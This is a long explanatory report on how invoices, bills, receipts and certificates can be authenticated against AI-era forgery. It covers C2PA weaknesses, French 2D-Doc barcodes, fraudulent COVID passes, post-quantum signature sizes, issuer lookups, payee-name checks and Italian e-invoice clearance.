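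An identity assertion is meant to close this gap. The separate Creator Assertions Working Group has designed one that lets an organisation add signed evidence of its own identity to the manifest, even when another company's service does the signing. If the supplier uses it, the clerk can see both the software and the supplier's name. It doesn't help her if her validator does not display the assertion or if she accepts invoices that lack one. She also depends on how the supplier's identity was checked. According to C2PA's security notes, the core specification no longer defines how an identity assertion must express identity, and the assertion's security depends on whichever scheme the signer picked.

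For regular suppliers, the specification also allows a validator to keep a private "address book" of certificates that its user has decided to trust. The factory could telephone the supplier, confirm the certificate and add it. However, this feature is optional and works only if the supplier signs with its own certificate. For an invoice, an organisational seal on the PDF is currently a more direct solution. C2PA is more useful for the lender's photograph of pallets, where it matters which device took the picture and what anyone did to it afterwards.

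### What the 2026 security analysis found

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., April 2026) is the first formal security analysis of C2PA. The researchers used a mathematical model of the protocol to search for possible attacks. They judged C2PA against five goals and concluded that it meets none of them. Two of the goals are C2PA's own: a validator should detect tampering with the manifest and changes to the bytes that the hash covers. The researchers added three more: signer and validator should agree on the time of signing, validators should agree with one another, and a validator should notice a change anywhere in the file.

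That verdict is strict because a goal counts as missed if any attack defeats it. An outsider who has no access to a signing key still can't change 12,400 to 42,400 in a C2PA-signed invoice without breaking the hash.

The most serious problem is revocation, because C2PA does not require validators to check for it. Under the specification, a manifest stays Valid unless a check returns "revoked", and skipping the check produces only an informational note. Golaszewski and colleagues say C2PA made the check optional out of concern for privacy, because a live query shows the authority which signer's file somebody is looking at. C2PA also forbids downloadable lists of all revoked certificates, on the grounds that they are large and slow to fetch. The researchers want these lists allowed, because downloading a whole list does not reveal which certificate is being checked.

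C2PA recommends that signing software attach proof of the certificate's good standing when it signs. This helps with keys stolen afterwards, but a checker relying on it alone would miss a later revocation for a fault that already existed at signing.

Timestamps are also easy to swap. The timestamp covers the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so anyone with the file can replace the timestamp. Validators then display the new date without a warning. An honest timestamping authority stamps only the current time, so a swap should only make a document look newer. That could still help a customer who wants a supplier's invoice to look late or to appear to postdate the certificate's expiry. The problem may extend beyond C2PA. UMBC, the university where most of the researchers work, says the analysis also applies to the general timestamping protocol, which PDF signatures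 use too.

The signature doesn't protect the parts of a file that fall in exclusion ranges. The specification allows a signing program to exclude only the manifest and descriptive data about the file, so the amount on an invoice should always be covered, but a photograph's location may not be. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone placed the GPS coordinates in an exclusion range, and the researchers inserted a false location that a conforming validator then displayed without flagging the change. A lender who wanted proof that the pallets were in the supplier's warehouse could have been given a photograph taken somewhere else.

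The same image could also pass in one validator and fail in another, much as the Bochum researchers found with PDF viewers in 2019. C2PA's guidance describes conformance as an "independent signal" that a product implements the standard correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues found that version 0.1 of the conformance programme certified products without technical review, largely on the makers' own reports. Shanley describes a technical and security evaluation that products must pass, so the programme may have become stricter since, but DigiCert has a commercial interest in the programme's reputation.

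Some records also became impossible to verify within months. An image that the office of Arizona's Secretary of State signed in a pilot project validated in January 2025 but failed a year later in two widely used tools, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers blame such failures partly on expired certificates and note that American rules require lenders to keep certain financial records for 25 months. C2PA's remedy is a trusted timestamp, which the signer can add at signing or any time before the certificate expires. Shanley warns that files signed under an interim trust list, which early adopters used for testing, may not count as trusted in future validators.

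### The Nikon Z6 III

In September 2025, researcher Adam Horshack showed that a firmware flaw in the Nikon Z6 III, a camera that could sign its photographs with C2PA, let him sign an AI-generated image, according to SoftwareSeni's *How to Build C2PA Signing Into a Cloud Media Pipeline*. He used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which lays a new shot over a picture already on the memory card. Horshack supplied the earlier picture himself, and the camera signed the combination as its own photograph.

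Nikon responded by revoking every C2PA certificate it had issued. This also undermined the signatures photographers had put on genuine pictures with the feature. Timestamps would not have helped, because the flaw had presumably been there from the start, so no date separated good signatures from bad ones.

Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues tested the fake in two conforming validators. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate, the one fact a user needed to understand the disagreement.

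Horshack didn't need to steal a signing key, because the camera signed what he gave it. An invoicing system can fail in the same way. In Shanley's example of DigiCert's signing service, a program sends a file with an account number and an API key, which is a kind of password for software, and gets the signed file back. A thief who obtained the supplier's credentials for such a service could submit an invoice with a new bank account and receive a valid signature. If the signature persuaded the clerk to skip her usual telephone call, the factory would be worse off than with an unsigned invoice.

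### The advice against high-stakes use, and C2PA's response

Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. They want C2PA to make revocation checks compulsory, tie timestamps securely to the signed content, protect the whole file and commission independent audits of certified products. Edward Zieglar, one of the eleven co-authors, works at the US National Security Agency, which had described the technology favourably in *Content Credentials*, a guidance sheet it issued with partner agencies in January 2025. Another co-author, Neal Krawetz, has criticised C2PA on his blog for years, but other people can reproduce the faults with a file and a public validator.

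C2PA does not seem to have responded to the study directly. When it released version 2.3 in January 2026, before the study, C2PA (2026) said it had updated how it validates data and detects tampering. The researchers confirm that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, released the same month as the study, addressed none of their remaining concerns. C2PA's July 2026 deployment guidance does not mention the study and still presents conformance as a way to reduce risk.

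The advice seems right when money depends on a document, at least until validators routinely check for revocation. Until then, a factory that uses C2PA should treat a Trusted result as one reason to believe an invoice, and should still confirm any change of bank account through another channel.

### False contents and lost signatures

A valid signature shows only who signed a file and that the signed bytes have not changed. C2PA says its records do not show whether the provenance data are true, and neither does a qualified seal. Seals therefore do not stop a shell company from issuing false invoices or a supplier from billing for valves it never delivered. They also do not stop a supplier from selling one invoice to two lenders, because a copy of a sealed file carries the same valid seal.

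Printing and scanning an invoice also removes its PDF signature, just as a screenshot removes a manifest. The scan may show a picture of the signature panel with the supplier's name, but software has no signature to check. A forger who cannot defeat the seal can therefore print the invoice, change the account number and email a scan. The clerk can stop this only by insisting on the original sealed file from any supplier known to use seals.

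C2PA advises users to always work with the original file. A factory can ask for the original from a supplier it pays every month, but a train conductor can hardly do the same with a passenger showing a picture of a ticket on a phone.

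## Can a signature survive printing and screenshots?

Printing destroys a PDF signature because the signature covers the bytes of the file, which a printout doesn't preserve. An issuer can instead sign the document's key data and print the data and signature together as a signed barcode, which standards call a visible digital seal. A scanner only has to decide whether each cell of the barcode is black or white, so it can recover exactly the bytes that the issuer signed, even from a photocopy or a compressed screenshot. The barcode also includes spare data, which lets the scanner repair a limited number of cells lost to a crease or a stain.

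A conductor can check the signature in a picture of a ticket on a phone, as German rail staff do. The same method works on paper bills, and France adopted it for household bills more than a decade ago.

### Checking an electricity bill in France

French residents often prove their address with an electricity or telephone bill. In a 2012 written answer in the Assemblée nationale's *documents administratifs*, the interior ministry quoted an estimate by the state modernisation directorate that residents used more than 15 million proofs of address a year. Identity cards had become harder to forge, so fraudsters were using false supporting papers to obtain genuine cards. The ministry's remedy was 2D-Doc, a signed barcode for the bills.

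Scandit's *French 2D-Doc*, the manual for a barcode reader, decodes a sample bill for an Angela Sample of Metz. The code holds her name, the postcode, the town and the country. It also holds the dates of issue and signing, a reference to the issuer's certificate, and the signature. CFONB's *Schéma de fonctionnement du CEV* (2020), from the French banks' standards committee, sets out what should happen when a customer hands such a bill to a bank or a government office:

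1. The clerk scans the code, and the software reads which certificate authority vouches for the energy supplier.
2. The software finds that authority in a directory kept by the scheme's governing body, which serves as the trust list.
3. It downloads the supplier's certificate, which contains the public key.
4. It checks that the certificate is valid and that the signature matches the data.
5. The clerk compares the data on the screen with the text printed on the bill.

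The last step, comparing the name on the screen with the name on the bill, is easy to skip, but the check doesn't work without it. A forger can copy the code from Angela's genuine bill onto one in another name, and the software will still find a valid signature.

Some code readers also skip the fourth step. Scandit's software, for example, decodes the code but does not check the signature against the trust list. A forger could fill a code with false details and a random signature, and a clerk using such a reader would see a convincing display.

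### What the signature leaves unprotected

The signature covers only the fields inside the code, so an image generator can redraw the rest of the page around a genuine code. Scandit's sample includes neither a street nor an amount, so a forger could change Angela's address to any street in Metz without invalidating the signature. On the 12,400-euro invoice, a code with the supplier's name and the amount would expose the bookkeeper's change to 42,400. It would not expose a new bank account unless the supplier had also encoded the account number.

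A visible seal is also easy to copy. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets passport standards, warns in its *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021) that such a seal gives no protection against cloning. This matters little for a proof of address, which names its holder, who may show it to several offices. But the seal is no more help than a sealed PDF when a supplier sells the same invoice to two lenders.

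The code also cannot correct a false statement by the issuer. CFONB's *Présentation générale du CEV* (2020) cautions that any error in the data at entry passes into the seal. Such errors are likely with French energy suppliers, which check neither a new customer's identity nor their address, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires économiques* (Berrios, 2026), a parliamentary report on a bill about energy contracts. In 85% of cases, signing up takes a few minutes by telephone. A fraudster can invent a name, choose an address and receive a genuine bill, and a 2D-Doc on that bill would pass every step of the check.

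The suppliers confirmed that a stranger can open a contract for an occupied home, which automatically cancels the occupant's contract. The parliamentary committee approved an amended bill that would require customers to show they have a right to live at the address. Until suppliers check this, a 2D-Doc stops people from altering suppliers' bills, but fraudsters can get the same identity card more easily by opening a contract at someone else's address.

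### Standards and other uses

ICAO designed its own version for visas and emergency travel documents, which are usually paper without a chip. The code starts with a header that identifies the country, the signer and the dates, followed by the holder's data and then the signature. The signer's certificate is too big to fit, so the header only refers to it, and the checker must obtain it separately. One advantage ICAO lists over traditional security printing is that each code is tied to one person's data, so there are no blank ones to steal. ICAO still wants travel documents to use chips wherever feasible.

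A more general standard, ISO 22376, covers seals on any document or object. According to the scope text in *Sécurité et résilience*, from Senegal's standards body ASN, it defines how to build and verify a seal but leaves the governance of each scheme to others. It also does not replace the French, German or ICAO specifications. A common format therefore lets one app read many kinds of seal, but the app still needs a list of whose certificates to trust in each scheme.

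German public authorities can use the *Central Seal Infrastructure (ZeSI)*, a service from Bundesdruckerei, the federal printing company, to add both a qualified seal to the PDF and a signed QR or Datamatrix code to the page. The seal protects the whole file as long as the document remains a PDF, and the code still works after printing. Anyone can scan the code with a free app.

In France, 2D-Doc spread to vehicle emissions stickers, disability cards and some payslips. CFONB reported in 2020 that work had begun on business invoices and till receipts. A 2013 decree forbids offices that issue identity papers from refusing a secured proof of address, but CFONB found no law requiring anyone outside government to seal documents or accept sealed ones. Software also slowed adoption, because reader software needed an update for each new type of document until a 2020 revision let it fetch a signed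 description automatically.

Since April 2017, Austria has required cash registers to sign each receipt and print the result in machine-readable form, usually as a QR code. The signed data include the register's number, the time, the totals at each VAT rate and a value computed from the previous receipt. That value links the receipts in a chain, so a shopkeeper who deletes a sale to hide it from the tax office leaves a gap.

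An employer with suitable software could use the same signature to detect an altered total or a receipt for a meal that never took place. The code does not include the diner's name, so a genuine receipt for a family dinner would still pass. When a register's signing unit breaks down, the shop may keep selling and print a note that the security device has failed, but a forger can print the same note.

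### Genuine signatures on false COVID certificates

The EU Digital COVID Certificate was a QR code, signed by a national authority, that recorded a vaccination, a test or a recovery. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) counts more than 2.2 billion certificates by the end of October 2022.

In October 2021 a Covid certificate for Adolf Hitler, with a birth date of 1 January 1900 and a valid signature, appeared online. Others followed for Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob. According to Republika's *Mickey Mouse and Hitler got Covid certificates following cyber attacks* (2021), a seller on a hacker forum made the Hitler code to convince a Dutch reporter that his offer of certificates for 300 euros was real. Threatpost (2021) scanned one of the circulating codes with Italy's official app, which accepted it.

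The European Commission told Threatpost that the signing keys were safe, though many people had assumed one was stolen. It said the certificates apparently came from people with valid credentials for national IT systems, or from someone misusing such credentials. The signatures correctly showed that the certificates came from the official systems, but not that anyone had been to a vaccination centre.

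French investigators found the same weakness on a much larger scale. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *182 000 faux passes sanitaires générés depuis leur instauration* reports that, in a case that began in Metz, forgers took pharmacists' login details from the website of their professional body and made between 5,000 and 10,000 passes. They earned about two million euros, or 200 to 400 euros a pass, which is consistent with the price on the hacker forum.

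Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Vaste coup de filet sur un réseau de faux passes sanitaires* reports that a nurse who had never given a COVID vaccination learned that his account had produced more than 54,000 passes in two months. Police suspected another group of hijacking the identities of 35 doctors to make at least 62,000 more.

French police had counted 192,483 false health passes by 30 December 2021 and fined 1,919 people for lending theirs, the interior minister told parliament, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Lutte contre la fraude aux passes sanitaires*. A waiter could catch a borrowed pass by asking for an identity card, but that check would not catch a false pass made out in the buyer's own name.

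In March 2022 the Commission still described the number of fraudulent or mistaken certificates as "very low", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU Digital COVID Certificate*. The French count equals about one in 8,800 of the 1.7 billion certificates that countries had issued by then. That ratio understates the problem, because it counts only the fakes that police found in one country, and many people held several certificates. Even so, the fakes were a small minority, which is easier to accept in a public health measure than at a bank or a border post.

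The fake EU vaccine certificates were harder to cancel than to find. Educated Guesswork's *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it* explains that revoking a signing key also cancels every genuine certificate signed with it, including printed ones. The EU system did not appear to have a way to revoke a single certificate. One alternative was to give every checker a list of hashes of the valid certificates. At 16 bytes per hash, a list covering Poland's nearly 40 million people would be about 640 megabytes.

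A list of the known fakes would be far smaller. The 182,000 that France had identified by late December would take up about three megabytes. But Paul-André Colombani, a member of parliament, said that only 3,600 of them were on the blacklist on 29 December. In reply, the minister discussed arrests and fines but gave no figure for cancellations.

The EU added an automatic exchange of revocation lists between countries in March 2022, more than eight months after the system started. Each country could choose how to pass the lists on to checkers' apps. By August, no member state required the certificate for travel within the EU.

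### Signatures that resist quantum computers

ICAO recommends the ECDSA signature scheme for its seals because the signatures are small, at 64 bytes with 256-bit keys. ECDSA and the older RSA both rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, which would let a forger work out an issuer's private key from its public key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published post-quantum standards to replace them in 2024.

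These replacements fit badly into a barcode. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of NIST's main new signature scheme, produces 2,420-byte signatures. The largest QR code holds 2,953 bytes at the lowest level of error correction, which leaves 533 for the document's data. At the next level it holds 2,331 bytes, less than the signature alone. The largest Data Matrix code, the format that 2D-Doc uses, holds about 1,556 bytes.

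The table shows the size of QR code needed to hold 80 bytes of data plus a signature, at the lowest level of error correction and excluding the blank margin. Each small square in the code is a third of a millimetre wide, the minimum ICAO recommends for ordinary inkjet printers.

| Scheme | Signature (bytes) | Side of the QR code |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 (in use now) | 64 | 1.5 cm |
| SQIsign | 148 | 1.8 cm |
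| HAWK-512 | 555 | 2.9 cm |
| Falcon-512 | 666 | 3.1 cm |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 5.6 cm |

Falcon looks like the best candidate. NIST chose it for standardisation in 2022, under the name FN-DSA, and its signature fits into a Datamatrix. It is hard to write Falcon signing software that does not leak the key, but an issuer that signs on a few well-guarded servers can manage that risk better than the maker of a cheap device. SQIsign would barely enlarge today's codes, but it is much newer, so cryptographers have had less time to attack it.

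HAWK shows why that time matters. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Anthropic's researchers had used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an attack that significantly weakens the scheme. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can confirm it by running the code. The attack affected no production system. HAWK's larger version would offer a wider security margin, but its signatures are 1,221 bytes, nearly twice the size of Falcon's.

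Barcodes can also gain space by using colour. Germany's information security office, BSI, has specified one with coloured cells, each of which can hold more data than a black or white cell. A black-and-white photocopier would ruin it, which makes it much less useful for a signature meant for paper.

The choice became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

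Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other large technology companies had backed the US government's call to speed up the change.

An issuer of signed barcodes can't tell from the statement whether ECDSA is among the weakened schemes. It has no reason to withdraw existing codes at once, but starting a new ten-year scheme on the assumption that ECDSA will last would be rash.

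### Documents that outlive their signatures

A town hall can't change a code that it has already printed, whereas a website can replace its certificate overnight. ICAO acknowledges that an issuer cannot update the data, keys or signature schemes of seals on existing documents.

Suppose a town hall issues parking permits for disabled drivers in 2027, signed with ECDSA and valid until 2037. If someone breaks ECDSA in 2031, a forger can compute the town's private key and sign a new permit. The date inside the code won't expose the forgery, because the forger can write 2027 there. The town must either cancel every genuine permit or let inspectors accept forgeries for six more years.

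The simplest precaution is to issue permits for two years instead of ten, though this would mean more paperwork for everyone. The town could also put an ECDSA and a Falcon signature in the same code, which would take 730 bytes in total. Inspectors' apps would have to check both from the start, so that a forger would need to break both schemes.

If the town has only used ECDSA, it can still make its old permits verifiable by sending inspectors a list of hashes of the genuine ones. At 16 bytes per hash, a list for 10,000 permits takes up 160 kilobytes, which any phone can store. The town can compile the list even after ECDSA is broken, provided it kept a trustworthy record of each permit when it issued it.

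## What happens when the checker asks the issuer directly?

An inspector with a phone signal can ask the town hall whether it issued the permit in front of her, so she does not need a list of hashes. The answer doesn't depend on any signature printed on the permit. This is called an issuer lookup, and it can work for any document whose issuer keeps records and will answer questions about them.

### How a lookup works

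Suppose the valve supplier offers its customers a lookup service. When the 12,400-euro invoice arrives, the factory's software reads the invoice number, 0418, from the PDF. It connects to an address that the factory saved when it first took on the supplier, and checks the server's certificate so that nobody in between can pose as the supplier or change the reply. It logs in and sends the number. The supplier's system finds the invoice in its ledger and replies.

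A reply that confirms only that invoice 0418 exists is of little use. The bookkeeper who changed 12,400 to 42,400 kept the invoice number, so his version would pass. Either the supplier has to send back the amount and bank account, or the factory has to send the details on its copy and ask whether they match. A lookup that compares these details covers origin and integrity about as well as a digital signature does, and it still works when the invoice arrives as a scan. It covers validity better, because it also shows whether the supplier has cancelled the invoice.

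However, a lookup is no better than a seal when the issuer is dishonest. A lender who suspects that the valves never shipped should ask the factory instead, since it would have to pay the invoice and knows whether the valves arrived. But the factory may not know if the supplier has sold the same invoice to another lender, and discovering that requires a shared registry.

### Replacing the document with data from its source

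If the checker can get the data from the source, it may not need the document at all. Bank statements are the clearest case. *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns* (Sexton, 2026) reports mortgage lawyer Peter Idziak's view that verification is now lenders' main task. *Bombay High Court restrains ex-Clippings CEO Vinayak Shrivastav from alienating assets* (Joshi) reports an allegation that a chief executive used forged papers, including false bank records, to obtain a $53.15 million loan in October 2025.

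In the EU and Britain, banks must share account data with licensed companies when the customer consents, so a lender there doesn't need a PDF bank statement. The applicant picks her bank from a list on the lender's website, logs in on the bank's own page, and approves access to particular accounts for a limited time. The bank then sends the balances and transactions straight to the lender or its data provider, so she can't edit them. She can still leave out an account that shows gambling debts, or borrow money from a relative for a week to raise her balance. In both cases the data would be genuine but misleading.

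Card data can replace receipts in much the same way. When an employee pays for dinner with a company card, the card issuer sends the employer the merchant's name, the date and the amount, and expense software matches them to the claim. A receipt made with an image generator has no matching payment. Amirtharaj Karuppaiah, chief technology officer of the expense-monitoring company Oversight, points out in Digital Transactions' *How Generative AI Is Rewriting Expense Fraud* (2026) that AI cannot generate a valid transaction ID. His company sells AI-based monitoring, but his observation suggests that looking for the payment would be a cheaper check.

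Card data would also help the honest employees who said in Emburse's survey that they had used AI to replace a lost receipt, because they would no longer need a receipt. Like Austria's signed receipts, it would not reveal that a dinner claimed as a business expense was a family dinner, since card data does not usually list what someone bought. It does not cover cash payments, and an employee who pays with a personal card would have to agree to share the record.

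### When the forger supplies the contact details

A lookup works only if the checker reaches the real issuer. A clerk who doubts an invoice and rings the number printed on it may be ringing the forger. In one American fraud, the conspirators agreed to set up fake websites and use fake phone numbers to keep deceiving investors (IRS, *Miami executive sentenced in Brooklyn federal court to 20 years in prison*). AI now also makes the person who answers more convincing. In November 2026 American prosecutors charged three men over an alleged $129 million fraud that used AI to impersonate executives and British lawyers (Law360, *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers*).

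Fake contact details were also central to an alleged fraud that the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025. Bankim Brahmbhatt's group of telecom companies included Carriox Capital, which bought other firms' unpaid invoices and borrowed against them. The lead lender was HPS Investment Partners, a private-credit firm. NDTV, citing the Journal, reported that HPS hired Deloitte to check randomly chosen customers when the lending began and later hired the accounting firm CBIZ for annual audits.

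Large carriers such as T-Mobile and Telstra supposedly owed the money on the invoices. Brahmbhatt's companies passed on emails from these customers as proof of the amounts, according to Republic World (2025). The Currency reports that in July 2025 an HPS analyst reviewing the invoices spotted an email domain that looked wrong. In one example, given in Bar & Bench's *Gujarat High Court freezes Bankai Group CEO's assets*, emails supposedly from the Belgian carrier BICS came from belgacomics.com instead of the company's real domain, bics.com. The false domain was plausible because BICS began as part of Belgacom.

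Ordinary email security would probably not have caught this. It checks that a message came from the domain in the sender's address, and whoever registered belgacomics.com could pass that check. The lenders needed to find each carrier's address for themselves and write to it.

The lenders' agent sued in August 2025. Its lawyers called the fraud "breathtaking" in scope, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock Ensnared by Loans Tied to Firms Accused of Fraud* (2025). Several of the companies filed for bankruptcy that month, and Wireless Estimator's *The great telecom invoice factoring illusion* reports that the filings list a secured debt to HPS of $552.6 million. According to The American Bazaar, Brahmbhatt's lawyer told the Journal that his client disputes the allegations.

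An independent director has since taken control of the companies, which are now suing their former chief. They allege that investigators identified 26 fabricated email confirmations in the names of 18 telecom companies, covering about $158 million of receivables. The average of about $6 million per email was enough to justify calling each carrier's published number. Bar & Bench also reports that a court-appointed officer traced about $190 million to a related company in Mauritius.

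On 2 November 2026 the Gujarat High Court froze the assets of Brahmbhatt and his associates after finding a prima facie case, meaning the claim looks strong enough to justify protecting the assets while the dispute continues. A Singapore court had granted a freeze ten days earlier. Neither freeze settles whether he committed fraud.

The companies are still examining their own books. In June 2026, according to ElevenFlo, which follows bankruptcy cases, their restructuring officer was looking into bad-debt write-offs of between $446 million and $641 million, all dated 1 June 2025, the month before the analyst's discovery. In September the court gave the companies until 2027 to propose a reorganisation plan. Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Telecom Companies That Borrowed From BlackRock’s HPS* (2025), citing an unnamed source, reported that federal prosecutors in Brooklyn were also looking into the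 group by November 2025.

### Guessable numbers, outages, cost and privacy

A lookup can also reveal too much. If the supplier numbers its invoices in order and returns the details for any number it receives, an outsider who has seen invoice 0418 can try 0417 and 0419 and read other customers' names and amounts. A forger can find a genuine number to put on a fake the same way. The supplier can require a login, as in the example above, or ask for the amount along with the number and limit wrong guesses.

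Another remedy is to print a random code on each invoice. Sixteen hexadecimal characters allow about 18 billion billion codes. If 10,000 of them belong to real invoices, someone making a million guesses a second would need about 58 years, on average, to guess one.

When the supplier's server is down, the factory must either hold up every payment or let every invoice through. If it lets them through, a forger only has to wait for an outage or cause one. A signed barcode does not have this problem, because a conductor's phone can check it offline, even in a tunnel.

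The cost of asking the issuer matters most for documents that cover small amounts. If a ten-minute phone call costs a company seven euros in wages, it is worth making for a 12,400-euro invoice but not for a lunch receipt. An automated query costs far less, but somebody has to build the service, and a restaurant has little reason to build one for its customers' employers.

Finally, the issuer learns where people use its documents. If a bank asks the electricity company to confirm Angela Sample's bill, the company learns that she is opening an account there. If a car-hire firm checked every driving licence with the issuing authority, the authority would have a record of the customers' travels. C2PA made its revocation check optional because of a similar worry. A signature avoids the problem because the bank can verify it without telling anyone.

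### Checking the account instead of the invoice

Contacting the issuer at an address the checker already knew can still fail if criminals have got into the issuer's systems. In 2024 an Australian construction firm paid a A$900,000 invoice sent from its supplier's genuine email address. Someone had compromised the supplier's system and changed the account details, according to ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026). The money went to criminals, and the firm's bank later recovered most of it.

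The construction firm would have found nothing wrong with the sender's address. If it had replied to ask whether the account had changed, the criminals might well have answered. A call to a phone number already on file would probably have exposed the fraud. Arun Chauhan, founder of Tenet Law, says in the ICAEW article that businesses are alert to a stranger asking them to change a supplier's account details, but less alert to an invoice from a supplier's real, hacked mailbox.

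A payee check works without examining the invoice. Before a factory pays, its clerk enters the supplier's name and account number. The factory's bank sends both to the bank that holds the account, which compares the name with its records. The clerk then sees a match, a close match, no match, or a notice that the check was not possible, and decides whether to go ahead. The bank that opened the account is in effect the issuer of the account number, and the factory's bank knows how to reach it.

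The clerk should take the name from the factory's supplier records. If she copies it from the invoice, a forger who changed both the name and the account number will get a match. A shell company will get one too, because the account is in its name.

In Britain this service is Confirmation of Payee, which the largest banks introduced in 2020. The EU's version, Verification of Payee, became compulsory for banks in the euro area on 9 October 2025. Both leave the final decision to the payer. Portugal already had a simpler system, in which the bank shows the account holder's name when a customer types an account number. Customers don't enter a name, so one copied from a forged invoice can't produce a misleading match, but they may not notice that the name on the screen is wrong. The system also lets anyone who has an account number find out whose it is.

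### Have payee checks reduced fraud?

Shortly before the check launched, the French central bank expected it to reduce the fraudulent substitution of account numbers (Banque de France, 2025). In France, fraud in which criminals manipulate people into making an online bank transfer rose from €244 million in 2024 to €376 million in 2025, according to Beau and Lasalle (2026) in *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel*. These figures can't show whether the check reduced fraud, because it was in force for less than three months of 2025.

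The half-year figures do not show an obvious early effect either. Banque de France's *Des taux de fraude maîtrisés sur l’ensemble des moyens de paiement* (2026) reported €245 million of manipulation fraud on cards and transfers combined in the first half of 2025. The full-year total was €516 million, which leaves about €271 million for the second half, when the check began. In the most common form of this fraud, a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank, and a victim who trusts the caller may ignore an on-screen warning.

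Portugal has the most encouraging official numbers. The Banco de Portugal estimates that its new transfer tools have blocked €6.5 million of attempted fraud since May 2024, when the name display began. It also says that manipulation fell from 60% of fraudulent transfers in 2023 to 16% in 2025. The Portugal Post's *Portugal Blocked €6.5M in Bank Fraud* (2026) reports that this kind of fraud was 21% lower in the first five months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, a period almost entirely before the name display began.

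The 21% drop is more informative than the fall in share, which can happen because other frauds grew. The comparison with 2023 may include a decline that had already begun, but a drop that large while payment fraud was rising in much of Europe is a good sign. Álvaro Santos Pereira, the bank's governor, concedes that the tools do not stop criminals who fake a bank's phone number.

Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, surveyed people in February 2026 and found that 68% of the population had noticed the check (*Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*). Half of those, or about a third of the population, said that it or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. Those transfers probably include many with mistyped account numbers, which are worth catching but are not fraud.

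British losses from frauds in which the victim authorised the payment were £576.4 million in 2025, according to obconnect's *APP Fraud Reimbursement*. Name checks had been running for five years by then, but the figure does not show that they failed, because it includes scams that no name check would catch, such as a seller who uses a real account and never sends the goods. obconnect says the checks stop scams at the point of payment, but it sells name-checking services.

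### Why most warnings are false alarms

Nearly a fifth of French payee checks found no match in December 2025 and January 2026, according to Cazenave and Hollette's *Verification of Payee*. The Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL, published similar early results.

| Result of the check | France | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 66% | 60% |
| Close match | 13% | 19% |
| No match | 19% | 14% |
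| No answer or check not possible | 2% | 7% |

Very few of the mismatches can be fraud. Figures in the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, the French payment-security body, imply about 6.4 billion transfers in 2025, of which roughly 290,000 were fraudulent. If 19% of all transfers had produced a "no match", payers would have seen about 1.2 billion warnings. Even if every fraud had triggered one, only about one warning in 4,200 would have concerned a fraud. The real share is probably higher, because fraud is concentrated in the single online payments that banks check most often, but a share a hundred times higher would still be only one in 42.

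Cazenave and Hollette, who work for the French bank Natixis, explain that many mismatches come from names. A company may invoice under a trade name while its bank holds the legal name, and even official bank-detail slips sometimes carry the wrong name. They suggest matching on a VAT or company registration number, which leaves less room for interpretation.

They also report that the check has hardly changed the number of transfers people make, which relieved banks that had feared customers would abandon payments. But if a fifth of checks find no match and the number of transfers stays about the same, most people who see the warning must be either correcting the name or paying anyway. A clerk who has dismissed thirty harmless warnings this month may well dismiss a warning about a fraudulent payment too.

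A company that pays the same suppliers every month can make better use of the result. If the valve supplier's account has matched since January and an invoice in June produces "no match", the clerk should call the supplier. Few companies worked this way in early 2026. Companies usually send payments to the bank in large files, and Cazenave and Hollette say most of their corporate clients were still assessing how to fit the check in. The EU regulation also doesn't require banks to let companies test their whole supplier list in advance, though treasurers want this.

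Criminals have started to adapt. Chrystel-Anne Pomel, an anti-fraud coordinator quoted in the same article, describes fraudsters who tell a company that the check works better for individuals and ask it to pay the supplier's finance director by name, presumably because they control an account in that name. Since May 2026, French banks have also shared a national file of accounts flagged for suspected fraud. This may help, because a bank can stop a payment to a flagged account even when the name matches.

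## Do invoice registries stop false invoices?

A payee check can show the factory whose account it is about to pay, but not whether the supplier sent the invoice. In a growing number of countries, the factory can check this with the tax authority. Suppliers there must send each invoice to a government system, and the invoice is legally valid only after the system accepts it. Tax specialists call this clearance.

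Governments introduced clearance to collect value-added tax (VAT), not to protect accounts departments. A business charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases, and sends the tax authority the difference. A supplier that hides a sale can keep the VAT it charged, and a buyer with an invoice for an imaginary purchase can subtract VAT that nobody paid. Clearance is good at exposing hidden sales but much worse at exposing imaginary purchases.

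### How clearance works

Suppose the valve supplier and the factory are both in Italy. The 12,400 euros then include 2,236 euros of VAT at 22%, and the invoice has to go through the Sistema di Interscambio (SdI), an exchange that the revenue agency runs:

1. The supplier's software writes the invoice as structured data, a file with a labelled field for each fact, such as the buyer's tax number or the total.
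2. The supplier sends the file to SdI.
3. SdI checks that the required fields are there, that both tax numbers exist, that the VAT adds up, and that the supplier has not already used the same invoice number that year.
4. If a check fails, SdI rejects the file, and in law the supplier has issued nothing. Otherwise SdI gives the file an identification number and delivers it to the factory.
5. The factory's software books the invoice from that file. Both companies can also open the stored copy on the revenue agency's website.

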